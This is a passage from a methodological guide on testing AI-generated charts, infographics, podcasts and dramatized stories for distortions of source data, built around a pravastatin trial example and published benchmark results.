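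Comparing ratios is often clearer. The placebo bar is 5.8 times as tall as the pravastatin bar (2.9 ÷ 0.5), but the risk is only 1.44 times as high (7.9 ÷ 5.5), so the drawn ratio is about four times the true one. The exaggeration is the same whichever group is used as the base, so the tester doesn't need to choose one. Readers can also understand these ratios without knowing what a lie factor is. A tester who needs a lie factor to compare with other work should use the control group as the base, because the relative risk reduction does too.

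### When an axis can start above zero

Bars should start at zero because readers compare their lengths. The rule is less strict for lines and dots, which show values by position. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studied charts that people had reported as misleading. Its two coders needed a third person to decide some cases, including truncated line charts.

A line or dot chart can legitimately have an axis that doesn't start at zero if zero is far from any value that could occur and a small change matters, as with body temperature. On an axis from 0 to 45 °C, a rise from 37 to 39 °C takes up about 4% of the height, so a serious fever looks almost flat. The lie factor is also meaningless here because zero is an arbitrary point on a temperature scale, so the same rise is 5.4% in Celsius and 3.7% in Fahrenheit.

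The pravastatin chart's axis should start at zero, because zero risk is meaningful and both bars fit on an axis from 0 to 10%. Stretching the axis to 100% would be the opposite mistake. The lie factor would be exactly 1, but both bars would be so short that the drug would seem to do almost nothing. The tester should record this as weakening the message.

Lo and colleagues point out other limits of the lie factor. It doesn't cover an upside-down axis, which can make a rise look like a fall. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value by the same amount, breaks the rule of proportion by design. For readers who understand it, this scale can be the best way to show exponential growth, such as the early spread of an epidemic.

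### A catalogue of misleading charts

A misleader is a design choice, such as a truncated axis, that makes correct data look different from what they are. In February 2021 Lo and colleagues collected 129,125 images from search engines and social media, mostly by searching for phrases combining words such as "misleading" and "chart". They went through 6,500 of the images in random order and found 1,979 charts of the types they wanted to study. They recorded at least one problem in 1,143 of these, and stopped when the last 100 flawed charts had produced no new kind of problem.

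The researchers catalogued 74 problems and grouped them by the stage at which each arises, from choosing the data to interpreting the finished chart. Truncated axes were the most common, followed by 3D effects, missing titles and dual axes.

These rankings show what people notice and complain about, so they are a poor guide to how common each flaw is in ordinary charts. Only one chart in the collection was reported for colours that colour-blind readers can't tell apart, although Lo and colleagues say this flaw is far more widespread. Of the 19 upside-down axes, 11 were versions of a single chart of gun deaths in Florida. *I Came Across a Junk* (2024), a later study of design flaws from the public's point of view, lists 76 flaws but classes only 38 as misinformation.

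The tester has to separate misleading flaws from merely annoying ones. MisVisFix, a tool that Das and Mueller built around Lo's catalogue, classifies problems as major (such as a truncated axis), minor (such as a missing title) or potential. For a distortion rate, it makes sense to count a flaw only if correcting it would substantially change the reader's conclusion, the same test as for an omission in a summary.

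Seven checks cover the most important misleaders in a chart drawn by code:

| Feature | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Axis start | Bars that begin above zero | A 30% reduction in risk looks like 83% |
| Scale | Uneven steps, a reversed axis or an unlabelled logarithmic scale | Years 1, 2 and 5 at equal distances make the last change look too fast |
| Sorting | Dates or categories in an order that creates or hides a pattern | Months in alphabetical order turn a steady rise into a zigzag |
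| Area | Icons that grow in both height and width | A placebo icon 1.44 times as tall and as wide covers 2.06 times the area |
| Dual axes | Two series with separate scales | Sales in millions and complaints in dozens seem to rise together |
| Omitted periods | A convenient start date, or a gap joined by a straight line | A recovery looks like growth because the earlier fall is missing |
| Title | A conclusion that the plotted values don't support | "Pravastatin saves lives" above a chart of first coronary events |

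The tester can find the first five in the code or the picture. The tester needs the source record to find the last two, because a chart doesn't show which years someone left out, and its title may be true of a different outcome.

A program can do some of this work. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used 57 formal rules to check charts written in Vega-Lite, a format that describes a chart as a list of fields, shapes and scales. Such rules give the same answer every time, but they work only on charts that the checker can parse. Of 1,981 real Vega-Lite charts, the researchers could translate only 307 into the form their rules required. When they asked models to repair flawed charts, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrected 94.3% of the violations. After such a repair, the tester should compare the values with the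 record again.

### How often models draw misleading charts

Nobody seems to have published how often a model chooses a misleading chart design when given sound data and an ordinary request. This is a serious gap because most chart requests are of this kind.

The Dutch study by Suleymanli and colleagues comes closest. They gave eight models 25 plain requests, such as one for the volume of cheese production, and scored the charts on 22 yes/no questions. They call a vertical axis that doesn't start at zero a "common flaw" that exaggerated small fluctuations, but they don't report how often it occurred. They also found time axes with periods out of order or unevenly spaced, because the dates were stored as text, which plotting libraries don't automatically recognise as dates.

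The scores cover much more than misleading design, including readable labels and tidy code. The best of the eight models, o1, scored 7.5 out of 10 for chart appearance and 7.4 for data handling. Advice on good design raised its appearance score to 7.8 but lowered its data score to 7.0. Claude 3.7, which could run its code, look at the chart and revise it, scored 8.9 for appearance and 9.4 for data handling. The revising probably helped, but the researchers didn't test Claude 3.7 without it, so part of the improvement may come from the newer model. All of these models are now well out of date.

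To measure how often a current model starts a chart's bars above zero, a tester can give it a few dozen records in which the difference is small but matters, ask for "a chart of these results", and count the charts where it does. The request shouldn't mention axes or honesty, because mentioning either could change the design.

### How practitioners check charts today

In September and October 2025, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people in eight countries who make data visualizations and use language models in their work. Most said they didn't fully trust the models, but their methods of checking varied widely:

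| Method | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few values | 5 |
| Comparing descriptive statistics, such as the lowest and highest values | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing the output with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

The most common method was to see whether anything looked wrong, and only three people mentioned going back to the raw data. These counts come from open conversations, so some people may have used methods they didn't mention. Looking at a chart is a good way to find overlapping labels or a missing region, but it won't reveal that a bar should end at 5.5 instead of 6.5. One participant warned that a model's work can look fine and be "slightly wrong", which is dangerous if nobody catches it.

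Descriptive statistics can reveal lost rows and wrong units, but if the model swaps the placebo and pravastatin values, the lowest and highest values stay the same. If 3 of the 60 values in a chart are wrong, a spot check of 5 random values has only a 23% chance of finding at least one error. Spot checks should therefore always include the values in the key quantity.

A chart also needs a fresh check after every change. One participant asked a model to shade certain US states on a map, and it missed one. When the participant asked for the missing state, the model added it along with the whole Eastern seaboard. A later attempt removed the seaboard and coloured in the Canadian provinces. The participant eventually finished the map by hand.

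Spivak and colleagues found that a chart is harder to check when the tool doesn't show the code that drew it. Some of the people they interviewed worked in Excel or Tableau and couldn't have read the code anyway. They could still ask for the plotted values as a spreadsheet and compare the important cells with the source.

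## Checking infographics and illustrations drawn by image models

An image model produces only a picture, so the tester has no program or table of plotted values to check. The model doesn't calculate how long each bar should be, so it can print a correct "5.5%" beside a bar as long as the one for 7.9%.

Digits are probably easier for these models than bar lengths because the prompt already contains the digits. The model has to work out the lengths itself by converting each number to a length, using the same scale for every bar.

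Recent image models are very good at rendering text. On *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests English and Chinese text in generated images, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 99.35 out of 100. They draw shapes less reliably. *ChartSync* (Yu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gave image models finished charts and asked for small changes, such as a new percentage in a pie chart. A model judge scored the text in all 870 tasks, and the shape in the 235 tasks where the new number also required a new shape, such as a wider slice.

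| Model | Score for the new text | Score for the matching shape |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 89 | 74 |
| Wan2.7-Image-Pro | 83 | 56 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 62 | 14 |

These scores are averages out of 100 with partial credit, so a score of 84 doesn't mean that 84% of the charts were right. The text scores also include the 635 tasks that needed no new shape, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the weakest of these four models often changed the number without changing the shape.

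A picture can also have the right text in the wrong place. *InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 281 requests for posters, receipts, technical diagrams and similar images. Of the 1,057 images that scored at least 90 out of 100 for text, 49% scored below 90 on colours and other attributes, layout, or the relationships between elements. In one chart, the label for the peak temperature pointed to a value that wasn't the peak. Many of the other failures were harmless, such as a workflow that ran down the page instead of across it.

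### Checking a picture by hand

Because correct text says little about the rest of the picture, labels, shapes and counts need separate checks:

1. Before generating anything, list what the picture must contain, including the groups, their values, the population, the period and a legend.
2. Compare every printed number with the record, including small ones on axes and in footnotes.
3. Measure the bars or areas and compare their ratio with the ratio of the values.
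4. Count repeated icons, both the coloured ones and the total.
5. Check the order of the items, and check that the legend matches the colours.
6. Generate the picture several times from the same prompt and check each version.

A tester can measure bars that start at zero even if the picture has no axis. In a chart of the pravastatin trial, the placebo bar should be 1.44 times as long as the pravastatin bar (7.9 ÷ 5.5). If the picture uses circles, their areas should have this ratio, so the placebo circle should be 1.2 times as wide (the square root of 1.44).

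Illustrations with no numbers need checking too. A picture of a healthy 30-year-old woman beside the words "Pravastatin prevents heart attacks" suggests that the result applies to her, although the trial studied only men aged 45 to 64. The tester can compare the people, setting and time shown in an illustration with the population and period in the reference entry.

### An icon display of the pravastatin result

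An icon display shows a risk as a number of coloured figures in a group, so 8 red figures out of 100 stand for a risk of 8%. It suits patients because they can see how many people don't have an event as well as how many do. But the pravastatin risks are 7.9% and 5.5%, and nobody can draw 7.9 people. The tester has to decide how to round before seeing any pictures:

| Figures in each group | Placebo | Pravastatin | Relative reduction shown | Men treated per event avoided |
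|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, rounding 5.5 up | 8 | 6 | 25% | 50 |
| 100, rounding 5.5 down | 8 | 5 | 38% | 33 |
| 100, with one half-coloured figure | 8 | 5½ | 31% | 40 |
| 200 | 16 | 11 | 31% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 55 | 30% | 42 |

With 100 whole figures, the display makes the drug look either too weak or too strong. Half-colouring one figure or using 200 figures brings the result within the rounding that the reference entry allows. Two hundred is probably better, because each coloured figure stands for a man who has a heart attack, and readers may wonder what a half-coloured one means. A thousand figures would be the most accurate, but few readers would count them, and the image model would have many more chances to make a mistake.

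If the display has to use 100 figures, the reference is 8 red figures for placebo and 5½ for pravastatin, with the exact percentages printed below. Here is how the checks might turn out for one picture:

| Check | Reference | Picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required items | Both groups, men aged 45 to 64, five years, legend | No period | Omitted |
| Printed numbers | 7.9% and 5.5% | 7.9% and 5.5% | Correct |
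| Total figures | 100 in each group | 100 and 99 | Altered |
| Red figures | 8 and 5½ | 8 and 4 | Altered |
| Size of figures | All the same | All the same | Correct |
| Order and legend | Placebo first; red means a coronary event | As required | Correct |

The percentages printed in this picture show that the drug reduced the risk by 30%, but someone who looks at the drawn figures will think it halved the risk, because 4 out of 99 is about 4%. The tester should record this as an altered value that strengthens the message, even though every printed number is correct.

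The missing 100th figure hardly changes the risk, but the tester has to count to catch the error, because eleven rows of nine look much like ten rows of ten. It helps to enlarge the picture, mark each figure after counting it, and count every row separately, because an image model can draw rows of different lengths.

Published rates for how often current models miscount icons in an infographic are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the IGenBench questions about whether a graphic contains all the required data and nothing extra, such as whether a chart has rectangles for exactly nine car brands. Nano Banana Pro passed 84% of these questions. Nano Banana 2 did best on the chart-editing tasks in *PaintBench* (2026), which scores precise edits by fixed rules. It scored 15.9% overall on those tasks and 32.3% for adding a bar to a bar chart. Neither test involved drawing exactly a hundred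 small figures, which is probably harder than drawing nine rectangles.

Results can also change from one attempt to the next. GDELT Project's *Turning The 2027 White House Budget Proposal Into An Infographic Using Gemini* describes a run in which Nano Banana 2 set all the data to zero and produced little more than an empty template. The second attempt, with the same model and settings, worked. A tester who generated only one picture could have concluded either that the model was useless or that it didn't have this problem. Even after ten correct pictures in a row, the true error rate could still be about one in four.

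### IGenBench's results

IGenBench, which Tang and colleagues published in January 2026, gives the most useful breakdown of where image models go wrong with data. The researchers collected 42,315 real infographics, mostly from online publishers of data graphics, and chose 600 that covered 30 types. An AI model described each infographic's design and extracted its data, and people corrected both. Every prompt included the description and the data, so the image models didn't have to find or invent any numbers.

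The researchers took yes/no questions from each prompt and added others about three things a prompt may not state directly: whether all the data are present, whether they are in the right order, and whether sizes match values. This produced 5,259 questions, about nine per infographic. The table shows the pass rates for some of the ten question types.

| Type of question | Average of ten models | Nano Banana Pro |
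|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | 21% | 84% |
| Data encoding (sizes and positions match values) | 26% | 86% |
| Data ordering | 27% | 90% |
| Annotations, including printed numbers | 40% | 93% |
| Title and subtitle | 54% | 98% |
| Decoration | 66% | 94% |

The averages include three models that passed only 10 to 13% of all the questions, so they are a poor guide to what a good model can do. But the best model, Nano Banana Pro, had the most trouble with the same things as the others. It got nearly every title right but failed about one in seven questions on data encoding. The true failure rate for encoding may be a little higher, because the model judge was more likely to miss an error there than elsewhere.

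Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of its questions, but only 49% of its infographics passed every one, because each infographic had about nine questions and failing any of them ruled it out. The two measures can also rank models differently. Seedream 4.5 passed more questions than GPT-Image-1.5 (61% against 55%), but only 6% of its infographics were fully correct, compared with 12% for GPT-Image-1.5. Both were bad choices for someone who needs a picture they can publish without changes, but GPT-Image-1.5 was the better of the two.

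On average, the models passed 53% of the questions about pie charts but only 25% of those about bump charts, which use crossing lines to show how rankings change. A model that draws good pie charts may not do as well with an unusual design.

Tang and colleagues also ran the test on 100 infographics published after the models' release. Most models did about as well as on the original 600, but GPT-Image-1.5's score fell from 52% of questions to 29%, possibly because its training data had included some of the original infographics. A test is therefore safer if it uses records that have not appeared online as finished graphics.

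The 51% failure rate for Nano Banana Pro's infographics differs from the rate at which they distort data. A missing decorative icon counts as a failure just as a missing country does. The test can also miss distortions, because a question about encoding often asks whether all the sizes in a chart look proportional, and a judge could answer yes when one bar is slightly too long. A test of the pravastatin chart would measure the length of each bar and ignore missing decorative icons.

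### Why another study found problems in 99 out of 100

*When AI Lies with Charts* (2026), a conference paper from June, reports a much worse result for the same model. A human expert and an AI model examined 100 infographics by Nano Banana Pro on 20 themes, using the catalogue of misleading charts by Lo and colleagues. They found at least one misleading element in 99 of the infographics. Recurring problems included fabricated data, inconsistent encodings, unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts and misleading framing. Problems with the origin of the data and contradictions within a graphic stood out in comparison with the charts Lo and colleagues collected from the web.

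The 99% and 51% figures for Nano Banana Pro measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as competing estimates of how often it misleads people. Tang and colleagues checked whether a graphic matched its prompt, while the later study measured whether it contained anything from a long list of possible flaws. If a prompt asks for 3D bars and the model draws them correctly, the graphic passes on that point in IGenBench but has a flaw in Lo's catalogue. A graphic that leaves out a requested cartoon robot fails in IGenBench, even though the omission misleads nobody.

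It also matters whether the prompt includes data. Every IGenBench prompt included a table, whereas a prompt that gives only a topic forces the model to supply its own numbers. A model given a table can still fabricate data, as with the sixteenth bubble in the website chart. A count of graphics with "at least one misleading element" doesn't separate data fabricated despite a table from data fabricated without one, or serious flaws from minor ones.

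The 99% figure is a strong reason to check these infographics before publishing them, but it doesn't measure how many would have changed a reader's conclusion. Measuring that would require a test that supplies the data and counts only flaws affecting the key quantity.

### Newer image models

Newer models still draw text more accurately than shapes. *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 image models detailed descriptions of infographics, including the position and size of every element, and compared each finished picture with its description. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the best model overall, scored 86 out of 100 for text but only 43 for position and size. Nano Banana Pro scored 89 and 39.

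The lower scores exaggerate the errors because they depend on how far each element in the picture overlaps the place where it should be. A small label moved by its own width can lose most of the points, even if nobody would notice, and a bar of the right length can lose points for being in the wrong place. The scores do show that an image model given exact coordinates may not follow them, so a tester still has to measure the picture even when the prompt specified every length.

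Ideogram 4, an open model trained on descriptions that include coordinates, did slightly better on position and size (47) but much worse on text (67). When it redrew one infographic, it kept close to the original layout but got the French and Japanese flags wrong. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst drew the flags correctly but put them in the wrong places.

### Errors that appear during editing

People rarely accept the first picture, and each round of changes can damage parts that were correct. At the end of 2025, the IT Division at Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, used the image model Nano Banana Pro to make a holiday card with statistics such as the number of support tickets the division had resolved. The first version was charming, but it left out some of the statistics and had the wrong title. Staff asked for a new title and subheading, then for other small changes.

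After a few rounds, "July 5th" had become "July Sth", CBORG had become "CBO6", and the section on security had disappeared. The staff started again with a more detailed prompt, but the text got worse with each edit until "Citations of LBL Papers" read "Citations of LBL Fapers". They then uploaded an earlier version as a reference for a new card. The new card had an ice castle with a happy elf in place of the security section, and the content section was missing.

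Readers will notice a misspelling like "Fapers", but not the loss of a section they never knew about. The process that turned a 5 into an S could also turn a 5 into a 6, which would look normal. The tester should therefore compare the whole picture with the reference list after every edit. Checking only the part that was supposed to change would have missed the lost security section.

This was one team's experience with one model, but Yu and colleagues found similar damage in their tests. In tasks that required a new shape, damage outside the edited area made up about 42% of the errors they recorded for Nano Banana Pro. Putting all the corrections into the original prompt and generating a new picture is often safer than editing the same one repeatedly. The new picture still needs a full check, because it may contain different errors.

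### Drawing infographics with code

In *InfoAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether code produces better infographics, since a plotting program calculates the size of every bar. Using the 600 IGenBench prompts, they compared a language model that wrote the whole infographic as code with their InfoAgent system, which combines code with an image model. The results for Nano Banana Pro come from Tang and colleagues.

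| Method | Questions passed | Infographics fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 82% | 32% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% |
| InfoAgent before repairs | 88% | 45% |
| InfoAgent after repairs | 93% | 59% |

Code alone did worse than the best image model, but its bars weren't necessarily less accurate. The questions also cover illustrations, icons and complicated layouts, which are hard to produce with code, and about 4% of the attempts produced no infographic at all. A different language model might have written better code.

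In InfoAgent, an image model paints the background and unimportant icons, while code draws the text, numbers, charts and legends, along with the arrows and labels that connect them. The system records the evidence behind each element, so when a check finds a wrong number, it can redraw that number and recheck whatever depends on it. It rejects any repair that would break an important element that had already passed. In 120 repairs that the researchers examined, InfoAgent's repairs changed an average of 12% of the picture, compared with 67% when a model generated the whole picture again. Smaller repairs leave fewer chances for the kind of damage that Berkeley Lab saw.

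Even this system often failed a stricter test. Li and colleagues wrote 200 requests, each with a fixed set of evidence and a checklist of the facts, labels and connections that the infographic should contain. After repairs, 28.5% of InfoAgent's infographics met every item on the checklist, compared with 21.5% when an image model drew everything from the same plan.

A different approach is to write a plan that people can check before anything is drawn. *Infogen* (Ghosh, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a document and lists the charts it will draw, with the type, data, labels and position of each. A language model turns this list into Python code, and another suggests corrections for up to five rounds. The tester can compare the numbers in the list with the reference entry and catch errors before the charts are drawn. However, Infogen's test documents were easier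 than most real reports because GPT-4o wrote them from finished infographics, so each document was built around the numbers the charts needed.

Code loses much of its advantage when nobody has the original data. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reconstruct the code for a chart from its image, change a value and draw the chart again. It scored 93 for updating the text but only 29 for changing the shape to match, far below the best image models. The new chart may match its code perfectly, but the model read the values in that code from the picture, so they may be wrong. A tester who receives a redrawn chart should ask for the original table and compare it with the values in the code.

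For the pravastatin display, the simplest solution is to have a program draw two groups of 200 figures, colour 16 in one and 11 in the other, and print the percentages below. An image model can design the figure or paint a background. The program should place the background behind the finished display, because an image model asked to combine the two might redraw the figures and change how many there are.

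## Checking podcasts, stories and dramatized examples

Suppose a patient asks a model to turn the pravastatin trial into a short story:

> Robert is 58 and has high cholesterol. His father died of a heart attack, and his doctor warns him that he will have one too. Robert starts taking pravastatin, and within weeks he has more energy. Five years later he dances at his daughter's wedding. The drug has saved his life.

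The story's only numbers are Robert's age and the five years, and both fit the trial, so a program that looks up numbers in the record would find nothing wrong. But in the story, a man is certain to have a heart attack without the drug and has none with it. In the trial, the risk was 7.9% without the drug and 5.5% with it.

To turn data about a group into a story, the model has to add a character, a scene, motives and a chain of causes, and the audience may assume that everyone in the record is like that one character. A podcast also adds speakers who react to the material. Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift* quotes Parsa Hejabi, a computer science PhD student, who says such systems usually extract information from the source, decide what matters most, write a script with transitions and explanations, and then produce the voices. Each step can introduce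 different errors, and even the voice or the music can add emotion that the source doesn't have.

### Harmless and harmful inventions

Many of the details a model invents for a story don't distort the key quantity. To check whether one does, the tester can remove it and ask whether a reader would then fill in any field of the reference entry differently.

| Detail in the story | Effect on the key quantity | Label |
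|---|---|---|
| Robert's name and the wedding | None | Harmless invention |
| Aged 58, high cholesterol | Fits the men in the trial | Supported |
| His father's death | Hints at a higher risk than the average man's | Unclear |
| "He will have one too" | Raises the risk without the drug from 7.9% to 100% | Altered |
| More energy within weeks | Adds a benefit that the record doesn't report | Unsupported |
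| "Saved his life" | Turns a first coronary event into a death, and credits the drug with one man's survival | Altered |

The same kind of detail can be harmless in one story and serious in another. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about uploaded documents and presents them in other forms. The news outlet Straight Arrow asked reporters to check 60-second videos the tool had made from their articles. According to Straight Arrow's *Google’s new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos*, one video had two officers arresting a blogger, although the article didn't say how many there were. The number hardly matters to a reader interested in free speech, but it could be the key quantity for one who wants to know whether the police overreacted. An invented quotation is unacceptable in anything presented as news or evidence, even if every figure is correct.

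### Checking every turn or scene

For a podcast, the tester should work from a transcript of the finished audio and number each turn (a stretch of speech by one host). The tester then lists the claims in each turn and labels them, using the same labels as for a written summary plus "harmless invention".

Conversations are harder to check because a claim can be spread over two turns. If one host asks whether pravastatin halves the risk of a heart attack and the other replies "exactly", they have claimed a 50% reduction, though neither turn makes that claim alone. The tester therefore has to read each turn with the one before it. The tester should also listen to the audio, since a synthetic voice may make "fifteen" sound like "fifty".

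The tester checks a story scene by scene, writing down who is in each scene, when it takes place, what happens and why. The reasons deserve the most attention because models often supply ones that the source doesn't give. For example, a NotebookLM podcast about two infrastructure projects in New York suggested that the mayor preferred one of them as a quick fix. The reporter told Straight Arrow that nothing in the article mentioned this.

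An AI-generated podcast can also replace missing context with something more familiar. Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, gave NotebookLM the papers for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen in Norway. The podcast left out that the state pays for education there and substituted the tuition-based budget model of American universities. A listener could misunderstand why the faculty was short of money, even if the sums were right.

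Rettberg also generated 20 podcasts from a PDF of a single blank page. The hosts treated the page as a puzzle, a conspiracy or a work of art, and in one episode a host recalled walking past a friend while looking at a phone. A tester can adapt this experiment by deleting the key quantity from a copy of the record and generating the podcast again. If the hosts still give a figure for the drug's benefit, it came from somewhere other than the record. A correct figure in the original podcast may then also have come from the model's training, which is quite possible with a trial this well known.

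### Scoring 1,500 documents turn by turn

The broadest measurement of podcasts comes from Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, published in July. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, with 300 each from academic research, law, policy, finance and medicine. Five models turned these into scripts in which a host asks questions and an expert answers. GPT-4o then scored the turns for how well the document supported them. On the scale that the researchers gave to human raters, 5 means that the document explicitly supports everything in the turn, 3 means that the turn includes some unsupported claims, and 1 means that it contradicts the document or has nothing to do with it. The score for a podcast with m turns is the mean:

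f = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average score, 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's with 3.75. Across all the models, policy documents scored highest (4.05) and academic papers lowest (3.38).

A mean score of 3.89 out of 5 doesn't mean "78% accurate", because a mean score is not an error rate. Ten turns average 3.9 if nine score 4 and one scores 3, which would be a fairly reliable podcast. They also average 3.9 if seven score 5, one scores 2 and two score 1, in which case three of the ten are mostly or entirely unsupported. The scores also don't measure numerical accuracy separately, so a harmless digression can lower a turn's score as much as a false percentage. One of the low-quality turns in the study just talked about why the environment matters, when the source was a handout for a course on environmental health.

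To check whether GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, the researchers had ten students rate 328 turns from 30 of the documents. The students agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.43 for the best method based on shared words. A correlation of 0.63 is good enough for comparing models over thousands of turns, but too weak for telling whether a particular turn is right. GPT-4o could have favoured its own scripts, but a Qwen judge also rated GPT-4o's scripts above Qwen's.

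All five models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Scoring each turn is still useful, and a tester can learn more by counting the turns with a distorted number as well as averaging the scores.

#### Repairing a turn before the next one

Dutta and colleagues also tested catch-n-repair, a method for correcting a script as the model writes it. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each new turn with the document and classifies the turn as faithful or unfaithful. If it flags a turn, the model writing the podcast must rewrite that turn using only facts stated in the document before continuing. This makes later turns less likely to build on a mistake.

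The researchers tried this on 40 documents they had kept out of training. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on documents from the original five fields and from 4.0 to 4.4 on documents from other fields. The gains were slightly larger with the Qwen judge. The scripts covered almost as much of each document as before.

These are modest gains, and the detector is the weak point. Its F1 score on unfaithful turns, which combines the share of flagged turns that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful turns that were flagged, was 67%. The labels used for scoring came from a larger model rather than from people. Like other methods that check only the claims made, this one can't find omissions. A rule that allows only stated facts might also remove a correct calculation, such as the 42 men treated per event avoided.

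### What listeners and reporters found

Other checks are smaller or less precise, but they involve products that people use. In December 2025 The Washington Post launched personalised AI podcasts of its news. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that in three rounds of internal tests, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet the newspaper's standards. Staff described mispronounced words, invented quotations and commentary that presented a source's view as the newspaper's own. Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the true share of seriously wrong scripts was probably lower. The figures also don't show how many scripts had a wrong number.

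Planetary scientists Ian Flynn and Sean Peters used NotebookLM to make podcasts from three papers about volcanoes on Mars. All three podcasts contained errors, always at the end, according to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026). One podcast went from the discovery of a volcanic feature to liquid water and the possibility of life, which the paper didn't mention. Three podcasts are too few to establish a pattern, but long written summaries by some older models also became less faithful towards the end. Podcast errors may also come at the end because hosts often close with what a finding could mean. A tester who can check only part of an episode should include the last few minutes.

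People who know the source well often call these podcasts accurate but still find fault with them. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports that, in a study of ten nursing papers, most of the papers' authors found the podcasts reliable, but some objected to inaccuracies and to words such as "groundbreaking". Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, asked 230 pharmacy students about podcasts made from three trials of treatments for urinary tract infections. Only 4% called their podcast inaccurate, but 32% of those who answered the question thought it misleading and 77% said it left out something important.

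The students had just presented the same trials in class, so they were well placed to notice if a podcast was misleading. But nobody checked their judgments, and the share who found a podcast misleading ranged from 20% to 48% depending on the trial.

NotebookLM can also do well. A reporter who had written a deliberately nuanced article on how parents decide about vaccines told Straight Arrow that the podcast represented each of her sources without pushing the listener towards a conclusion. It also invented a helpful metaphor, comparing the immune system to a sleepy security guard, which counts as harmless under the test above.

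### Data videos

A data video combines moving charts with narration or subtitles. The tester checks the words and values the same way as for summaries and charts, but also has to check the timing. To do this, the tester pauses the video at each number and compares what the narrator has just said with what is on the screen. If the narrator says "5.5%", which is another group's figure, while the placebo bar is highlighted, a viewer may think it is the placebo group's.

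Movement can also suggest something false. If the placebo bar shrinks until it becomes the pravastatin bar, the animation shows one group of men getting healthier, but the trial compared two separate groups. Having both bars grow from zero side by side would be better.

Researchers have begun to test models on this task, but they mostly score the quality of the storytelling. In *DATAREEL*, Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the data behind 328 animated charts from YouTube and asked them to write code for a new animation. A model judge scored the code for narrative quality, insight, similarity to the original narration and whether it carried out the intended animation. None of these scores measures how many values differ from the table. The researchers noticed that one animation by Claude Opus 4.5 showed an incorrect gap of 45 points, but they don't say how common such errors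 were.

In *DataMagic*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make videos from 109 samples of tabular data. GPT-5 working alone scored 2.13 out of 5 for quality. An earlier paper, also called *DataMagic* (2026), lists the five parts of that score: meeting the request, insights, narrative, animation and appearance. A video could therefore score low because it was dull or badly timed, even if every value in it was correct.

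Xie and colleagues argue that models which generate video directly as pixels often invent numbers, and that nobody can trace what they draw back to the data. Their system first writes a specification that links each chart and animation to particular fields in the table, then draws the video from it. A tester can read the specification, as they could read the code for a chart, but it doesn't guarantee that the narration describes the chart correctly.

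### Is the example typical?

A story can mislead through its choice of main character even if every scene passes a check. Suppose the model removes the doctor's warning, the extra energy and the claim about Robert's life, and ends with "Thanks to pravastatin, Robert never had the heart attack he was heading for". There were probably men like that in the trial, but whether the story misleads depends on how many there were and whether the reader learns that number.

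For the typicality test, the tester writes down the group that the character belongs to, calculates from the record what share of the source population that group makes up, and checks whether the story gives this share. For 1,000 men who take pravastatin for five years, the trial suggests:

| What happens to the man | Men out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Has no coronary event, and would have had none on placebo | 921 |
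| Has no coronary event, but would have had one on placebo | 24 |
| Has a coronary event despite taking the drug | 55 |

Robert belongs to the second group, which is 2.4% of the men, or about one in 42. A story about a man who took the drug and had a heart attack anyway would represent more than twice as many people. A story about the typical man would be accurate but dull, because he took a pill every day for five years and gained no benefit he could notice.

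Nobody can tell the 24 from the 921, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same man on placebo. If Robert has had no event after five years, the chance that this is because of the drug is 24 in 945, or about 2.5%. "Thanks to pravastatin" is therefore probably false for any particular man, although it is worded as fact.

The 24 is also a net figure. If the drug caused events in a few men, it must have prevented them in more than 24. The confidence interval for the relative reduction corresponds to a range of about 13 to 34. If the drug saves Robert's life in the story, he represents an even smaller share of men. Deaths from any cause fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about one man in 110, and the confidence interval for that result includes no effect.

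An honest version can keep Robert and change the ending:

> Five years later Robert has not had a heart attack, but nobody can tell whether pravastatin is the reason. Of every 1,000 men like him who take the drug for that long, about 24 avoid a first coronary event because of it, and 55 have one anyway. The rest would not have had one even without the drug.

Some stories are about unusual people for good reason. A patient deciding about an operation may want to know what a rare complication is like to live with. Such a story passes if it states how rare the complication is. If the record doesn't give the share of patients affected, the tester should write "not stated" and fail any story that presents the character as typical. One of the NotebookLM videos made this mistake with an article about a power line in Texas. The article's reporter told Straight Arrow that leaving out who was speaking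 made the experience of people at one ranch look like a universal truth.

#### Composite and invented characters

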